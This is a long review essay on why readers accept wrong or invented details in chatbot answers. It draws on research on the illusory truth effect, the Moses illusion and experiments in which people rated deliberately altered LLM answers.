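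Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. On average, participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random repeated statement would be rated above a random new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. Repetition raised the ratings of true and false statements by similar amounts.

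Repeating a statement in different words seems to raise belief in it as much as repeating it exactly, although only 16 of the 366 results came from tests of rewording. So someone who has often heard that antibiotics don't cure colds should find that advice more believable however a chatbot phrases it. Repetition had almost no effect in studies where participants judged the truth of each statement when they first encountered it.

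None of this shows that belief in a familiar gist extends to a new detail. McLennan (2023) tested partly familiar claims in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*. Participants rated how interesting they found 40 trivia claims, such as "the Nile River flows northwards". Later they judged whether a second set of 40 claims were true or false. Some were exact repeats, some were new, and some combined a familiar part with a new one, as in "the Nile River is the longest river in Asia". The familiar part was the subject of the sentence in half of these mixed claims and the rest of the sentence in the other half.

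| Experiment | Participants | Typical delay | Repeated claims compared with new ones | Partly familiar claims compared with new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 | 10 minutes | 25 points more often judged true | 4 to 5 points less often |
| 2 | 208 | Almost three days | 15 points more often | Between 2 points less and 3 points more often |
| 3 | 208 | Almost three days | 13 points more often | Within about 1 point |

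Repeating a claim exactly made it more believable every time, but claims with only one familiar part never showed a clear gain. Participants in the first experiment might have remembered the original claim after ten minutes and treated the mismatch as a sign of falsehood. McLennan therefore ran a second experiment with a delay of almost three days, which should have made the original harder to remember, but the partly familiar claims were still no more believable than new ones.

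McLennan's third experiment tested whether a statement feels easy to process only by comparison with harder ones. Some participants saw the partly familiar claims among repeated ones, and others saw the same kind of claims among new ones. Both groups judged the partly familiar claims true almost equally often. The experiment could have missed a small effect, since its margin of error allowed for a gain of up to about seven points.

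This result doesn't contradict the half-truth effect, because McLennan varied how familiar the claims were, not whether participants knew they were true. Half of the trivia claims were false, and participants never learned which. McLennan had also dropped any claim that nearly everyone judged true or nearly everyone judged false. At the test, the partly familiar claim appeared without the earlier claim beside it. Participants never saw a new detail attached to something they knew to be right, so they had no reason to trust its source more. The experiments do count against the simpler idea that a few familiar words are enough to make a whole sentence seem true.

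### Ease of processing or coherent links

The standard explanation of the illusory truth effect is processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or thinking about a statement. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes this inference as learned from experience, because ease and truth often go together.

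Things other than repetition can also make a statement easier to process. People have given higher truth ratings to statements in an easy-to-read font or in easily understood speech. McLennan cites an experiment in which people found "woes unite foes" truer than "woes unite enemies", presumably because it rhymes. However, *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* notes that varying the visual contrast of statements has given mixed results, whereas the effect of repetition is very robust.

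In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, Unkelbach and Rom (2017) propose the main alternative, that people judge a statement by what its parts refer to in memory and how coherently those references are linked. Someone who reads that the Nile flows northwards forms a link between the river and the direction. On a second reading the link is already there, so the statement seems true. That link doesn't make the claim that the Nile is the longest river in Asia seem true, because the claim connects the Nile to something else. The theory therefore predicts McLennan's result.

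A coherent statement can also seem true the first time someone reads it. In *The illusory certainty*, Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) give the example of a claim that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey. A person may know only that California has large birds of prey and that condors are big, but the claim fits both facts. The same claim about a California sparrow hawk doesn't fit together, because people don't think of sparrows and hawks as large. The two birds are an illustration, and Stump and colleagues didn't compare them in an experiment. They found that repetition made people more confident in their judgements, by 0.62 to 0.75 points on a six-point scale after ten minutes and by 0.15 to 0.30 points after a week.

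The two explanations overlap, since coherent links may help make a statement easy to process. Contradictions help separate them. Suppose people read that most accidents at work occur on Mondays, and later judge a statement that most occur on Fridays. The second statement should be easy to read because nearly all its words are familiar, but it conflicts with the link between accidents and Mondays. In one of Unkelbach and Rom's experiments, people rated contradictions of earlier statements as less true than new statements. They also responded to the contradictions faster, which suggests that they found them easier to process but still believed them less.

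Memory seems to matter here. McLennan describes a study by Silva and colleagues in which people read statements and later rated contradictions of them. They rated the contradictions as less true than new statements immediately after reading, but as more true a week later. Perhaps by then they remembered the topic but not the original claim.

The explanations make different predictions about how a reader will judge an invented detail in the reply about colds, compared with the same detail after an unfamiliar, neutral opening. Trust in the source, which Barchetti and colleagues suggest as a cause of the half-truth effect, leads to a third set of predictions.

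| Explanation | The number of adults, after correct and familiar advice | The trial's finding, after the same advice | The number of adults, after a familiar myth that the reader rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | More believable | More believable | More believable |
| Coherent links | No change | More believable | No change |
| Trust in the source | More believable | More believable | Less believable |

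Fluency depends only on familiarity, so a well-known myth should make the detail as believable as a well-known fact would. Coherence depends on how well the detail fits the advice, which gives a reader some reason to expect that antibiotics made no difference in the trial, but no reason to expect 1,846 participants instead of 1,300. Only the explanation based on trust in the source predicts that the number becomes more believable because the advice is correct.

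Some findings do support the fluency account. Begg, Armour and Kerr reported in 1985 that people rated new statements as truer when the topic had appeared earlier in the experiment, and Arkes and colleagues reported a similar result in 1991. Both results conflict with McLennan's, possibly because half of McLennan's test claims were partly familiar. McLennan points out that familiar items have more influence in memory tests when they are few, because they stand out, and suggests varying the proportion of familiar claims.

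In 2012, Newman and colleagues showed that a photograph can make a claim more believable without proving anything. One group of participants saw celebrities' names and quickly judged whether each person was alive, while another group judged whether each was dead. Some names came with a photograph of the person at work. When the celebrity was unfamiliar, the photograph made people more likely to answer "true" to either claim, even though it couldn't have been evidence for both. A short verbal description had a similar effect. Photographs also raised belief in general knowledge claims, such as that giraffes are the only mammals that cannot jump.

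One explanation is ease of processing. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that people tend to judge a claim true when it is easy to imagine. A picture of a person makes claims about that person easier to imagine. But a photograph might also remind people of loosely related facts that seem to fit the claim, which is closer to the coherence account.

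The study's verbal descriptions are more relevant to chatbot answers. They put related but inconclusive information right beside a claim, and people believed the claim more. Chatbot answers often surround an invented date with correct background in the same way. But the experiment didn't test whether the truth of a description makes the claim beside it more believable, because Newman and colleagues compared having a description with having none, rather than a true description with a false one. False descriptions might have increased belief just as much.

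### Belief in what a claim implies

If belief depends on fit, believing one claim should make people more likely to believe others that follow from it. Mikell and Powell (2025) tested this in *Illusory implications*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 1,020 participants. They wrote 24 pairs of statements about history, and the first statement in each pair was false. In half of the pairs, it implied another falsehood. For example, "The Tour de France has been held every year since its inception in 1903" implies that the race took place during both world wars. In the other half, it contradicted something true. For example, "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986" contradicts the fact that the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003 with its crew on board.

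Participants read some of the first statements, knowing that they might be false. Later they judged a set of second statements, only some of which came from pairs whose first statement they had read. In the second experiment, they did this before seeing any of the first statements again, so that they would not feel pressure to be consistent. They were more likely to believe a second statement if it followed from something they had read, and less likely if it conflicted with it. Fluency does not easily explain the drop in belief, because having read about astronauts should make a related statement easier to process.

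The effect was small. Mikell and Powell's simplified true-or-false analysis implies that people who would otherwise call a statement true half the time would do so about 57% of the time in the first two experiments and 53% in the third. The third estimate was compatible with no effect, but the main analysis, which used the full six-point scale, found an effect in all three experiments.

The main analysis also estimated how much more people believed a second statement merely because its topic was familiar, whether or not it fitted the first statement. In each experiment this gain was positive but too small to distinguish from zero. The average across the three, with more weight on the more precise estimates, is about 0.11 on the scale of the analysis, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.19. The same average for the effect of implication is 0.21. This comparison is rough because the experiments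 shared the same 24 pairs, but it suggests that familiarity with a topic helps a little and that fit helps more. A real but small effect of topic could also explain why Begg, Armour and Kerr found one and McLennan didn't.

*Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* reports that people rated a statement as truer than a new one even when it followed from earlier statements only by a faulty inference. For example, someone might conclude that Anna is a friend of Carl because Anna is a friend of Ben and Ben is a friend of Carl. A fabricated detail could gain credibility from the same kind of mistake. A reader who has just learned that viruses cause colds might accept a made-up claim that some antiviral drug cures colds, because it seems to follow.

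In their first experiment, Mikell and Powell also had a separate group read the false statements labeled as facts, which is how chatbots usually present their claims. On the main scale, the effect on implied statements was 0.35 in this group, about twice the 0.17 in the group that knew some statements were false. Belief may therefore spread more strongly in a chatbot answer than in most of the laboratory work.

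However, Mikell and Powell gave people claims that were mostly new to them. A reader who has long known that antibiotics don't cure colds already expects a trial to find no benefit. Such a reader may well accept the invented finding, but would probably have accepted it without reading the advice again. The gist of an answer should most influence someone who learns it from that answer and believes it.

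Letting belief spread in this way, or even relying on repetition, isn't necessarily irrational. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate if the source is usually right but sometimes wrong. A good chatbot fits that description. However, the model concerns repetition of the same statement, and an invented sample size may appear only once.

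### Lies inside true accounts

People who want others to believe a lie often surround it with truth. In a survey of 194 people published by Verigin and colleagues in 2019, self-described good liars commonly named this as one of their strategies. A chatbot answer with a correct gist and an invented source resembles such a lie, although the liar knows which part is false.

Much of the research on these embedded lies concerns how people build them. In 2025, Loconte and Kleinberg had participants write a true account of something in their lives, then rewrite it with lies added and mark the lies afterwards. The typical deceptive version was still about two-thirds true, and most of the false material drew on the writer's own past experience. In 2021, Verigin and colleagues found that lies inside truthful stories were similar in quality to lies inside wholly invented ones.

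Loconte and Kleinberg trained a language model to distinguish the true accounts from the deceptive ones. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the wording of the two versions differed very little. But the model classified whole accounts, and its limited accuracy doesn't show that people believe a lie more because of the truth around it. An account that is two-thirds true also contains fewer false statements to find, which could itself make the deception harder to detect.

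To test whether the surrounding truth matters, researchers would have to put the same lie in a true account and in an invented one, then ask judges about that lie alone. The 2021 result would make the experiment easier to interpret, because if liars produce equally good lies in both kinds of account, a difference in belief is more likely to come from the surrounding account than from the lie.

### Which explanation fits best

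Coherence fits these results better than processing fluency does. It explains why people did not find partly familiar claims more believable, and why they believed statements less when those statements conflicted with earlier ones. Supporters of the fluency account would have to explain why people responded to contradictions faster but still believed them less. The photographs and the small gain from a familiar topic suggest that ease of processing has some influence of its own, and it may often work together with coherence.

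Trust in the source is harder to assess, because most of these experiments gave participants no reason to think about who was making the claims. Ye and colleagues did find that repetition lowered belief when participants had learned that a source was unreliable, for instance that every statement in a female voice was false. The experimenters provided that information, whereas someone reading a chatbot answer has to infer the source's reliability from the answer itself. Barchetti and colleagues' participants may have done so, but the second experiment suggests that they mainly lost trust after a false opening.

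The correct advice should therefore make some details in the reply about colds easier to believe, but not all to the same degree. A reader who has just accepted that antibiotics don't cure colds will probably find it easier to believe that both groups in the trial recovered at the same speed. The date, the number of adults and the names Harlow and Dente don't follow from the advice, so coherence doesn't make them more believable. They would become more believable if the correct advice made the reader trust the chatbot more, an effect that Barchetti and colleagues proposed but didn't measure.

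## Why do people miss wrong details, even ones they could have caught?

A reader can also overlook a wrong detail without judging whether it is true. The Moses illusion is the best-studied case. Erickson and Mattson published the original experiments in 1981, and Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) summarise them in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*.

Erickson and Mattson told participants that some questions might contain a wrong word that made them impossible to answer. People who knew the right name still answered 52.3% of these distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. In a second experiment, participants judged whether statements were true or false, and the wrong name came first, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" instead of Noah. The rate of missed errors fell to 26.5%. In a third experiment, more people missed the error when the wrong name was closer in meaning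 to Noah, and the effect disappeared with "Nixon".

The drop to 26.5% can't be attributed to focus alone, because the task also changed from answering questions to judging statements. Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) lists later experiments that separate the two effects. In one of them, Brédart and Modolo (1988) used only statements and varied only the emphasis. People missed the error 9.2% of the time when the sentence began "It was Moses who took two animals", and 34.1% of the time when it began "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took".

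Asides get less scrutiny too. Baker and Wagner played people sentences with false information in either the main clause or a subordinate one. Listeners caught 89% of the errors in main clauses and 81% of those in subordinate clauses. When people read short paragraphs and underlined anything false, the figures were 80% and 69%. In sentences with two clauses joined by "and", people caught about as many errors in the second clause as in the first, so the difference doesn't come from attention fading as a sentence goes on. The reply about colds has its invented date in such an aside, "published in March 2011".

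### Politeness, laziness and haste

People might notice that Moses is wrong and answer "two" anyway, because they can tell what the questioner meant. Or they might not care enough to check. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested both possibilities in four experiments with 914 participants.

They turned the questions into a multiple-choice quiz with "can't say" among the options, so nobody had to go along with a bad question to be helpful. In the first experiment, 98 students each saw 20 distorted and 20 sound questions, and answered 49% of the distorted ones as if they were sound. The second experiment, with 200 Americans online, also asked about each fact directly afterwards. Excluding questions about facts a participant didn't know lowered the rate only from 54% to 52%.

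The last two experiments offered some students money. They gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, but could skip a question by choosing "don't know". At the higher rate, a perfect score earned €12 on top of the basic €4. These are the average results for the 20 distorted questions, with both experiments combined:

| Pay per question | Answered as if sound | Recognised as unanswerable | "Don't know" |
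|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.92 | 8.75 | 1.75 |
| 15 cents | 8.24 | 8.96 | 2.28 |
| 30 cents | 7.78 | 9.13 | 2.37 |

The higher pay reduced the illusion from 45% of distorted questions to 39%, but more than half of that reduction came from people choosing "don't know". The number of questions they answered correctly hardly changed. Money seems to have made them more cautious without making them much better at spotting errors. The reduction in the illusion was statistically significant in the combined data, but in only one of the two experiments.

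Extra time helps somewhat more. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had 100 people answer questions within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then answer again with no time limit. Participants recognised 20% of the distorted questions as unanswerable on the first attempt and 36% on the second, so they still missed most of them even with unlimited time.

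People who fell for the illusion had some sense that something was wrong. In their quick first answers, they were 72% confident on average when they got a distorted question wrong, compared with 90% when they got a sound question right. Some may not have known the fact, which would also lower confidence. But Beucler and colleagues found that people who fell for the hardest distortions were more confident than those who fell for easier ones. That would fit with the doubt coming partly from a faint sense of the error, but it also means that people have the least doubt about the errors they are most likely to miss.

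### How a sentence passes on a partial match

*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) uses earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit to rule out two more explanations. People spend at least as long reading the wrong word when they miss the error as when they catch it, so they aren't skipping over it. Studying the relevant facts beforehand made people faster and better at answering but no better at detecting distortions, so trouble recalling the facts doesn't explain the misses either.

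What remains is the comparison between the sentence and memory. Kamas and colleagues propose that people accept a sentence if enough of it matches what they know. For the Moses question, this works roughly as follows:

1. The words "animals", "each kind" and "Ark" all activate the reader's memory of the story of the flood.
2. "Moses" activates it as well, because Moses shares many features with Noah. Both are old men with beards in the Bible, and both have a story about water.
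3. The total activation passes a threshold, so the reader treats the remembered story as the one in the question and retrieves "two".
4. The reader would compare the words more carefully only if the total fell short. "Nixon" has no connection to the story, and it also takes up some of a limited supply of activation, so the total is much more likely to fall short.

Kamas and colleagues printed the wrong word in capitals to test whether drawing attention to it helps. People still missed the error 25% of the time, compared with 34% without capitals. When a word was capitalised, they also rejected more questions that had no error, 9% instead of 4% in one experiment and 6% instead of 4% in the other.

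People can catch more errors either by getting better at telling wrong from right, which psychologists call a gain in sensitivity, or by calling more things wrong, which they call a shift in bias. A reader who rejected every detail would catch every invention but would be useless as a checker. Capital letters made people somewhat more sensitive and somewhat readier to call things wrong. Brédart and Modolo's result is also in doubt because they didn't include matching true statements about Noah, so people may have become readier to reject any statement of the form "It was X who".

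First answering a question about something that distinguishes Moses from Noah, such as which sea Moses parted, improved people's sensitivity to distortions without a clear shift in bias. They missed 30% of distortions instead of about 42%. Kamas and colleagues conclude that people match words by their features. Printing "Moses" in capitals draws attention to all his features, including those he shares with Noah, whereas the question about the sea draws attention to a difference.

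Memory could hardly work without such loose matching, because people seldom meet a fact in the exact words they learned it in. Kamas and colleagues mention a man with an extraordinarily exact memory who had trouble recognising faces because their expressions kept changing.

### What this means for an invented detail

Partial matching suggests that people will miss a wrong detail if it is of the right kind. For example, "Sioux" in the altered answer about Geronimo names another Native American people who fought the United States in the nineteenth century. A reader who knows that Geronimo was Apache could still miss it, but would probably notice "Norwegian". Language models' errors tend to be of the right kind, such as the believable but wrong titles they gave for Kalai's dissertation.

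The reader can only compare the details of the Harlow and Dente trial with what they know about trials in general. The two surnames, the year and the number of adults are all normal for a medical trial, so nothing prompts a closer look. The reader would be more likely to notice an implausible detail, such as a date of 1811 or six billion participants.

A correct gist may make such oversights more likely. Speckmann and Unkelbach report that the illusion is stronger when a distorted question shares more terms with the correct version. The correct parts of an answer could help a wrong detail go unnoticed in the same way. In an experiment, this would look like carry-over, since people would accept the detail more often after a true gist, but they would accept it because they overlooked the error, not because they trusted the source.

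Some evidence comes from a 1993 study in which Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Between 26% and 46% of people noticed that survivors don't need burying in versions about a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% when the crash involved bicycles. The error was the same, but burial fits a plane crash much better because people expect many deaths. In another version, adding information relevant to the place of burial lowered the share of people who noticed from 76% to 49%.

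The surrounding text doesn't always matter so much. When Hannon and Daneman made the rest of a question point more strongly to its answer, the share of correct responses fell by only three or four percentage points. The wording about survivors was also a trick that depended on one familiar scenario. None of these experiments compared true surrounding text with false, so they show that a fitting context can hide an error, but not that a correct gist does.

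Readers' existing beliefs also affect how they check claims. In *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) had people judge claims on disputed scientific topics such as biofuels. Participants made more mistakes on false claims that agreed with their views. In another task, they only had to say whether a word was spelled correctly, so the truth of the claim was irrelevant. They were slower to say yes after false claims that contradicted their views, but showed no clear delay after false claims that agreed with their views.

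Readers seem to check what they read against memory all the time, even when nobody asks them to. But they often compare a claim with their opinions instead of the facts.

### Why exact details are hard to check from memory

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Edelson and colleagues used to distinguish gist truth from verbatim truth, adds a reason based on memory. Reyna and Brainerd, the psychologists who developed it, propose that people store what they read in two separate forms, a verbatim memory of the exact words and numbers and a gist memory of the meaning. People form both at the same time, but the verbatim memory usually fades faster, and people tend to reason from the gist when it is good enough for the task.

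A pharmacist might tell a patient to leave four hours between rilpivirine and an antacid. A week later, the patient could still correct a chatbot's advice to leave two hours. Eventually, though, they might remember only to keep the two drugs apart, and the chatbot's advice would then agree with everything they remember.

Reder and Kusbit's experiments fit the idea that people find it easier to work with gist. In one, they told some participants to ignore small errors and answer what the question was getting at, and others to watch for errors and take each question literally. The first group gave 76% correct responses and the second 57%. However, partial matching predicts the same result. Fading memory for exact wording also can't explain the Moses illusion itself, because people made the same mistake soon after studying the facts. It is a more likely explanation for missed errors in dates,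 doses and sample sizes, which most people remember exactly for only a short time, if at all.

### Knowledge that readers have but do not use

People who miss an error can also later repeat it as fact. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, asked participants general knowledge questions, and two weeks later gave them stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". On a later test, participants repeated errors from the stories in answer to questions they had previously got right, even those they had answered with the highest confidence. Knowing the correct answer beforehand did not reduce the effect of the errors.

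*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* found that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew better. It calls this sort of failure "knowledge neglect", meaning people don't rely on what they know when a statement is easy to process. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges part of that account with two experiments that support a model in which people use their knowledge first. The disagreement is about how people judge a statement when they are considering whether it is true, which readers of a story or a chatbot's answer often aren't doing.

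The Moses questions had a similar after-effect. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people who had seen a distorted question later gave its wrong term as the answer to a direct question 13.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for people who had seen the question with no name in it. This after-effect also makes the illusion harder to measure, because researchers usually check what participants know after the experiment and leave out the facts they get wrong. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, point out that this probably makes the illusion look smaller than it is, since missing an error causes some people to fail the check.

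Reading slowly doesn't seem to help with stories. In one experiment, people repeated more of the errors afterwards when the stories were presented more slowly, but fewer when they were asked to mark each sentence that contained an error. According to *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, studying the correct answers shortly beforehand also gave some protection, while recalling them from memory did not. It is unclear why studying helped here when it hadn't helped people notice distorted questions. Perhaps they still missed the errors in the stories, but the recently studied answer came to mind first on the later test.

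Expertise only partly protects people from missing wrong details. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested biology and history graduate students on questions from both fields. Some questions contained errors, such as one that asked in which US state the forty-niners searched for oil, when they actually searched for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later, but they still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined. A doctor reading medical advice from a chatbot should therefore notice more mistakes than a patient, but may still miss some that they would recognise if someone pointed them out.

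### Rare errors

Half of the questions in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments were distorted, but errors are much rarer in everyday ChatGPT answers, according to OpenAI's figures. That rarity may make them easier to miss. Bottoms and colleagues found that people catch more errors when errors are common, and Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching for targets miss them more often when they are rare. Orchinik and colleagues argue that falsehoods are harder to detect when most of the surrounding information is true.

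Part of this may be a sensible response to the odds. Suppose that a reader gets a feeling of suspicion about 60% of wrong details and 10% of correct ones. The chance that a suspicious detail really is wrong depends on how many details are wrong in the first place:

| Share of details that are wrong | Chance that a suspicious detail is wrong |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the quizzes | 86% |
| 12.7%, OpenAI's figure for o3 | 47% |
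| 4.5%, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5's reasoning version | 22% |

For 4.5%, the calculation is

> (0.045 × 0.6) ÷ (0.045 × 0.6 + 0.955 × 0.1) = 0.22

Someone who looked up every suspicious detail in an answer would find an error almost half the time with o3, but only a little over one time in five with GPT-5. Readers who learn this from experience will probably start to ignore their suspicions, even though they can tell right details from wrong ones as well as before. That would be a shift in bias, but their sensitivity could also fall if they stopped reading closely.

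So as models improve, readers should catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Those errors may also be harder to spot if developers find it easier to eliminate obvious errors, such as naming Nixon instead of Noah as the builder of the ark, than plausible ones, such as naming Moses.

Even so, readers will usually be better off with a more accurate model. If a model makes 100 errors in a thousand details and readers miss half, they miss 50. If a better model makes 20, they can't miss more than 20, however careless they become. The improvement could backfire only for people who were already good at catching errors. Someone who missed a tenth of the 100 errors missed 10. With the better model, they would miss more than that if they overlooked over half of the 20. A professional fact-checker could be in that position, but given the results above, most readers probably aren't.

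Researchers could test the prediction by inserting the same wrong details into the same chatbot answers and varying only how often the other answers contain errors. Participants would need to judge correct details too, so that researchers could separate sensitivity from bias. Some of the wrong details should contradict facts participants had shown they knew weeks earlier, because people can't overlook a conflict with a fact they never learned. Researchers could also make the gist true in some answers and false in others to see whether a correct gist makes readers less watchful.

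The main obstacle is the number of judgements each participant has to make. If 2% of details are wrong, a participant has to judge about 500 details to see ten errors, and ten errors give only a rough estimate of what share that person would miss.

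## How well do people spot invented details in AI answers?

Most of the experiments described so far used sentences written by psychologists. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) instead tested people on answers from a chatbot. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answer each one in two or three sentences. After checking those answers, they told the model to play a game it could win by proving it could hallucinate. In one version, it had to change minor details or add "an exciting twist", while in the other it had to make substantial, noticeable changes. Each of the 54 questions then had a genuine answer, a subtly altered one and a heavily altered one.

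Each of 419 people in the United States read 18 answers, six of each kind. They could press buttons to like, dislike or share an answer. They then rated each answer's accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"), with 3 meaning "unsure".

| Answer | Mean rating | Rated accurate (4 or 5) | Unsure | Rated inaccurate (1 or 2) | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
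| Genuine | 3.99 | 72% | 19% | 8% | 71% | 10% |
| Subtly altered | 3.21 | 48% | 24% | 29% | 52% | 28% |
| Heavily altered | 2.43 | 25% | 22% | 53% | 34% | 48% |

Participants classified 72% of the genuine answers correctly, but only 29% of the subtly altered ones and 53% of the heavily altered ones. Nahar and colleagues put chance at 40%, because two of the five points on the scale count as correct. By that standard, participants did worse on subtle alterations than they would have by picking ratings at random.

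But someone choosing at random would also call 40% of the genuine answers inaccurate, while the participants did so only 8% of the time. A fairer comparison is between that 8% and the 29% of subtly altered answers that they rejected. They could tell the two apart to some degree, but they leaned strongly towards believing the answers. The scoring also counts "unsure" as a failure, although it is the best response from someone who doesn't know whether an answer is accurate.

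Readers may do worse in ordinary use. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, far more than a chatbot normally gives, and people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare. Participants also knew that the answers might contain hallucinations, and they spent about 43 seconds on each. But they hadn't asked the questions and had no stake in the answers.

About half of the participants saw every answer with a label warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The label increased the share of subtly altered answers that people rejected from 25% to 32%, and the share of heavily altered ones from 48% to 57%. It had almost no effect on genuine answers, which people rejected 9% of the time without the label and 8% with it. In the terms used for the Moses illusion, the label increased people's sensitivity rather than shifting their bias.

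This is evidence that ignorance isn't the whole explanation. If readers couldn't tell real claims from invented ones, the label would have made them more doubtful of both. Some participants must have had relevant knowledge that they didn't use until they saw the label, which is oversight. However, the questions were about popular myths, which many people know at least something about. A label couldn't help a reader recognise that Harlow and Dente never ran a trial. Even with the warning, participants failed to reject 68% of the subtly altered answers.

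The label made people dislike altered answers more often, but it didn't clearly reduce likes. Participants liked 52% of the subtly altered answers while rating only 48% accurate, and liked 34% of the heavily altered ones while rating only 25% accurate. So they liked at least 4% of the subtly altered answers and 9% of the heavily altered ones without then rating them accurate. They may have tolerated the errors, clicked hastily because the buttons came before the accuracy question, or been amused, since one heavily altered answer described the sun as neon green. ChatGPT's developer uses similar buttons to improve the model, so it matters that a like doesn't always mean the reader believed the answer.

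### Does a web search help?

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, ran a similar experiment with 560 participants and answers from three newer models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Each participant read nine answers, three of each kind. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for the question beside each answer. A third group had to run the search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had typed in.

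| Group | Genuine | Subtly altered | Heavily altered | Overall opinion of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
| Search results beside the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| Participant ran the search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

Without search results, participants rated subtly altered answers only 0.32 points lower than genuine ones. The gap was 0.62 when search results appeared beside the answer and 0.74 when participants searched for themselves. Search helped, but the average rating of a subtly altered answer stayed on the "accurate" side of the scale, even though the results included at least one correct answer in about 91% of cases.

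Some participants may have skimmed the results or not searched at all, and about a third of the screenshots required as proof were unusable. For invented details, the choice of query probably matters more. The pre-filled query was the question itself, and participants left it unchanged 97% of the time. Searching for the question works well for checking the gist of an answer but poorly for checking its details. A search on whether antibiotics cure colds would bring up health websites that confirm the advice without mentioning the invented Harlow and Dente trial. To discover that the trial was invented, the reader would have to search for it by name.

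A search like that might even do harm. Participants who searched rated genuine answers 0.18 points higher than people who saw the answers alone, so finding support for an answer made them think better of it. If the gist is right but a detail is invented, the same search would support the gist, and the reader's increased trust might carry over to the detail. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants rated only whole answers.

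Outside the laboratory, fewer than one in three users regularly verify what AI systems tell them, according to an industry survey cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025).

Nahar and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoyed thinking hard. Those who enjoyed it more gave lower ratings to heavily altered answers, but not to subtly altered ones. They were still more confident in their ratings of all three kinds of answer. Similarly, in the Moses illusion experiments, paying people to be accurate made them more cautious but not much better at finding errors. Willingness to think does little good if a reader has nothing to compare a claim with, so Nahar and colleagues' result points to ignorance as a reason people miss subtle changes.

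People had some sense of their own difficulty. Without search results, their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.91 for genuine answers, 3.74 for heavily altered ones and 3.53 for subtly altered ones. A developer could use that doubt by offering to check a claim when the reader hesitates, but might prefer not to, given the ratings in the last column of the table. Both groups with search results rated the model about 0.2 points lower on an average of scores for competence, reliability, likability, helpfulness and willingness to use it again. Part of that drop may reflect the extra effort of reading search results, but Nahar and colleagues also attribute it to people learning that the model had been wrong.

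Among people who saw neither a warning nor search results, genuine answers scored about 4.0 in both experiments. Subtly altered answers rose from 3.3 in the first to 3.7 in the second, and heavily altered ones from 2.6 to 3.0. In their 2024 paper, Nahar and colleagues had predicted that newer models such as GPT-4 would be little more convincing than GPT-3.5. The higher scores suggest that they were too optimistic, though the researchers had also revised the instructions, dropping the game and asking for changes to "minor but important information".

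### What the altered answers changed

People believed the subtly altered answers, which kept more of the truth, more than the heavily altered ones. This isn't clear evidence of carry-over, because the alterations also changed the gist. One question asked what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The genuine answer was white, the subtly altered answer was a pale violet hue, and the heavily altered answer was neon green. Colour is the whole point of that question, so both altered answers get the gist wrong. People may have found pale violet more believable because it is closer to white.

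Another question asked how Napoleon's height compared with that of his male contemporaries. The answer treated as genuine gave his height as 1.69 metres and called it slightly below average. The subtly altered version gave 1.63 metres, called this notably shorter than average and said it was why he was known as the "Little Corporal". The heavily altered version gave 2.18 metres. The subtle version agrees with a popular belief, so a reader might accept it because they had heard it before. TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to elicit mistakes like this, so a slight change to a correct answer will sometimes reproduce a popular myth.

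The researchers' quality check makes the problem worse. To make sure the altered answers were wrong, they tested whether each one entailed the genuine answer, meaning that the genuine answer must be true whenever the altered one is. In both studies, they kept a question only if two language models agreed that neither altered answer did.

This excludes the most relevant kind of answer, a correct one with an invented detail added. Suppose the genuine answer says only that antibiotics don't cure colds because viruses cause them. The reply with the Harlow and Dente trial includes that whole statement, so it entails the genuine answer, and a strict entailment test would have rejected it. An alteration could pass if it replaced a correct detail with a wrong one, such as two hours instead of four between rilpivirine and an antacid.

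A reader who notices one invented detail in an answer with a correct gist might well still rate the answer "somewhat accurate", which is a reasonable description of it. The scoring would count that reader as deceived, so some of the apparent failures could be tolerance of the error or good judgement about the answer as a whole.

Researchers could use the published data to compare ratings of the subtly altered answers that still answer the question correctly with ratings of those that don't. Higher ratings for the answers with a correct gist would be consistent with carry-over, but also with tolerance, because nobody rated the details separately.

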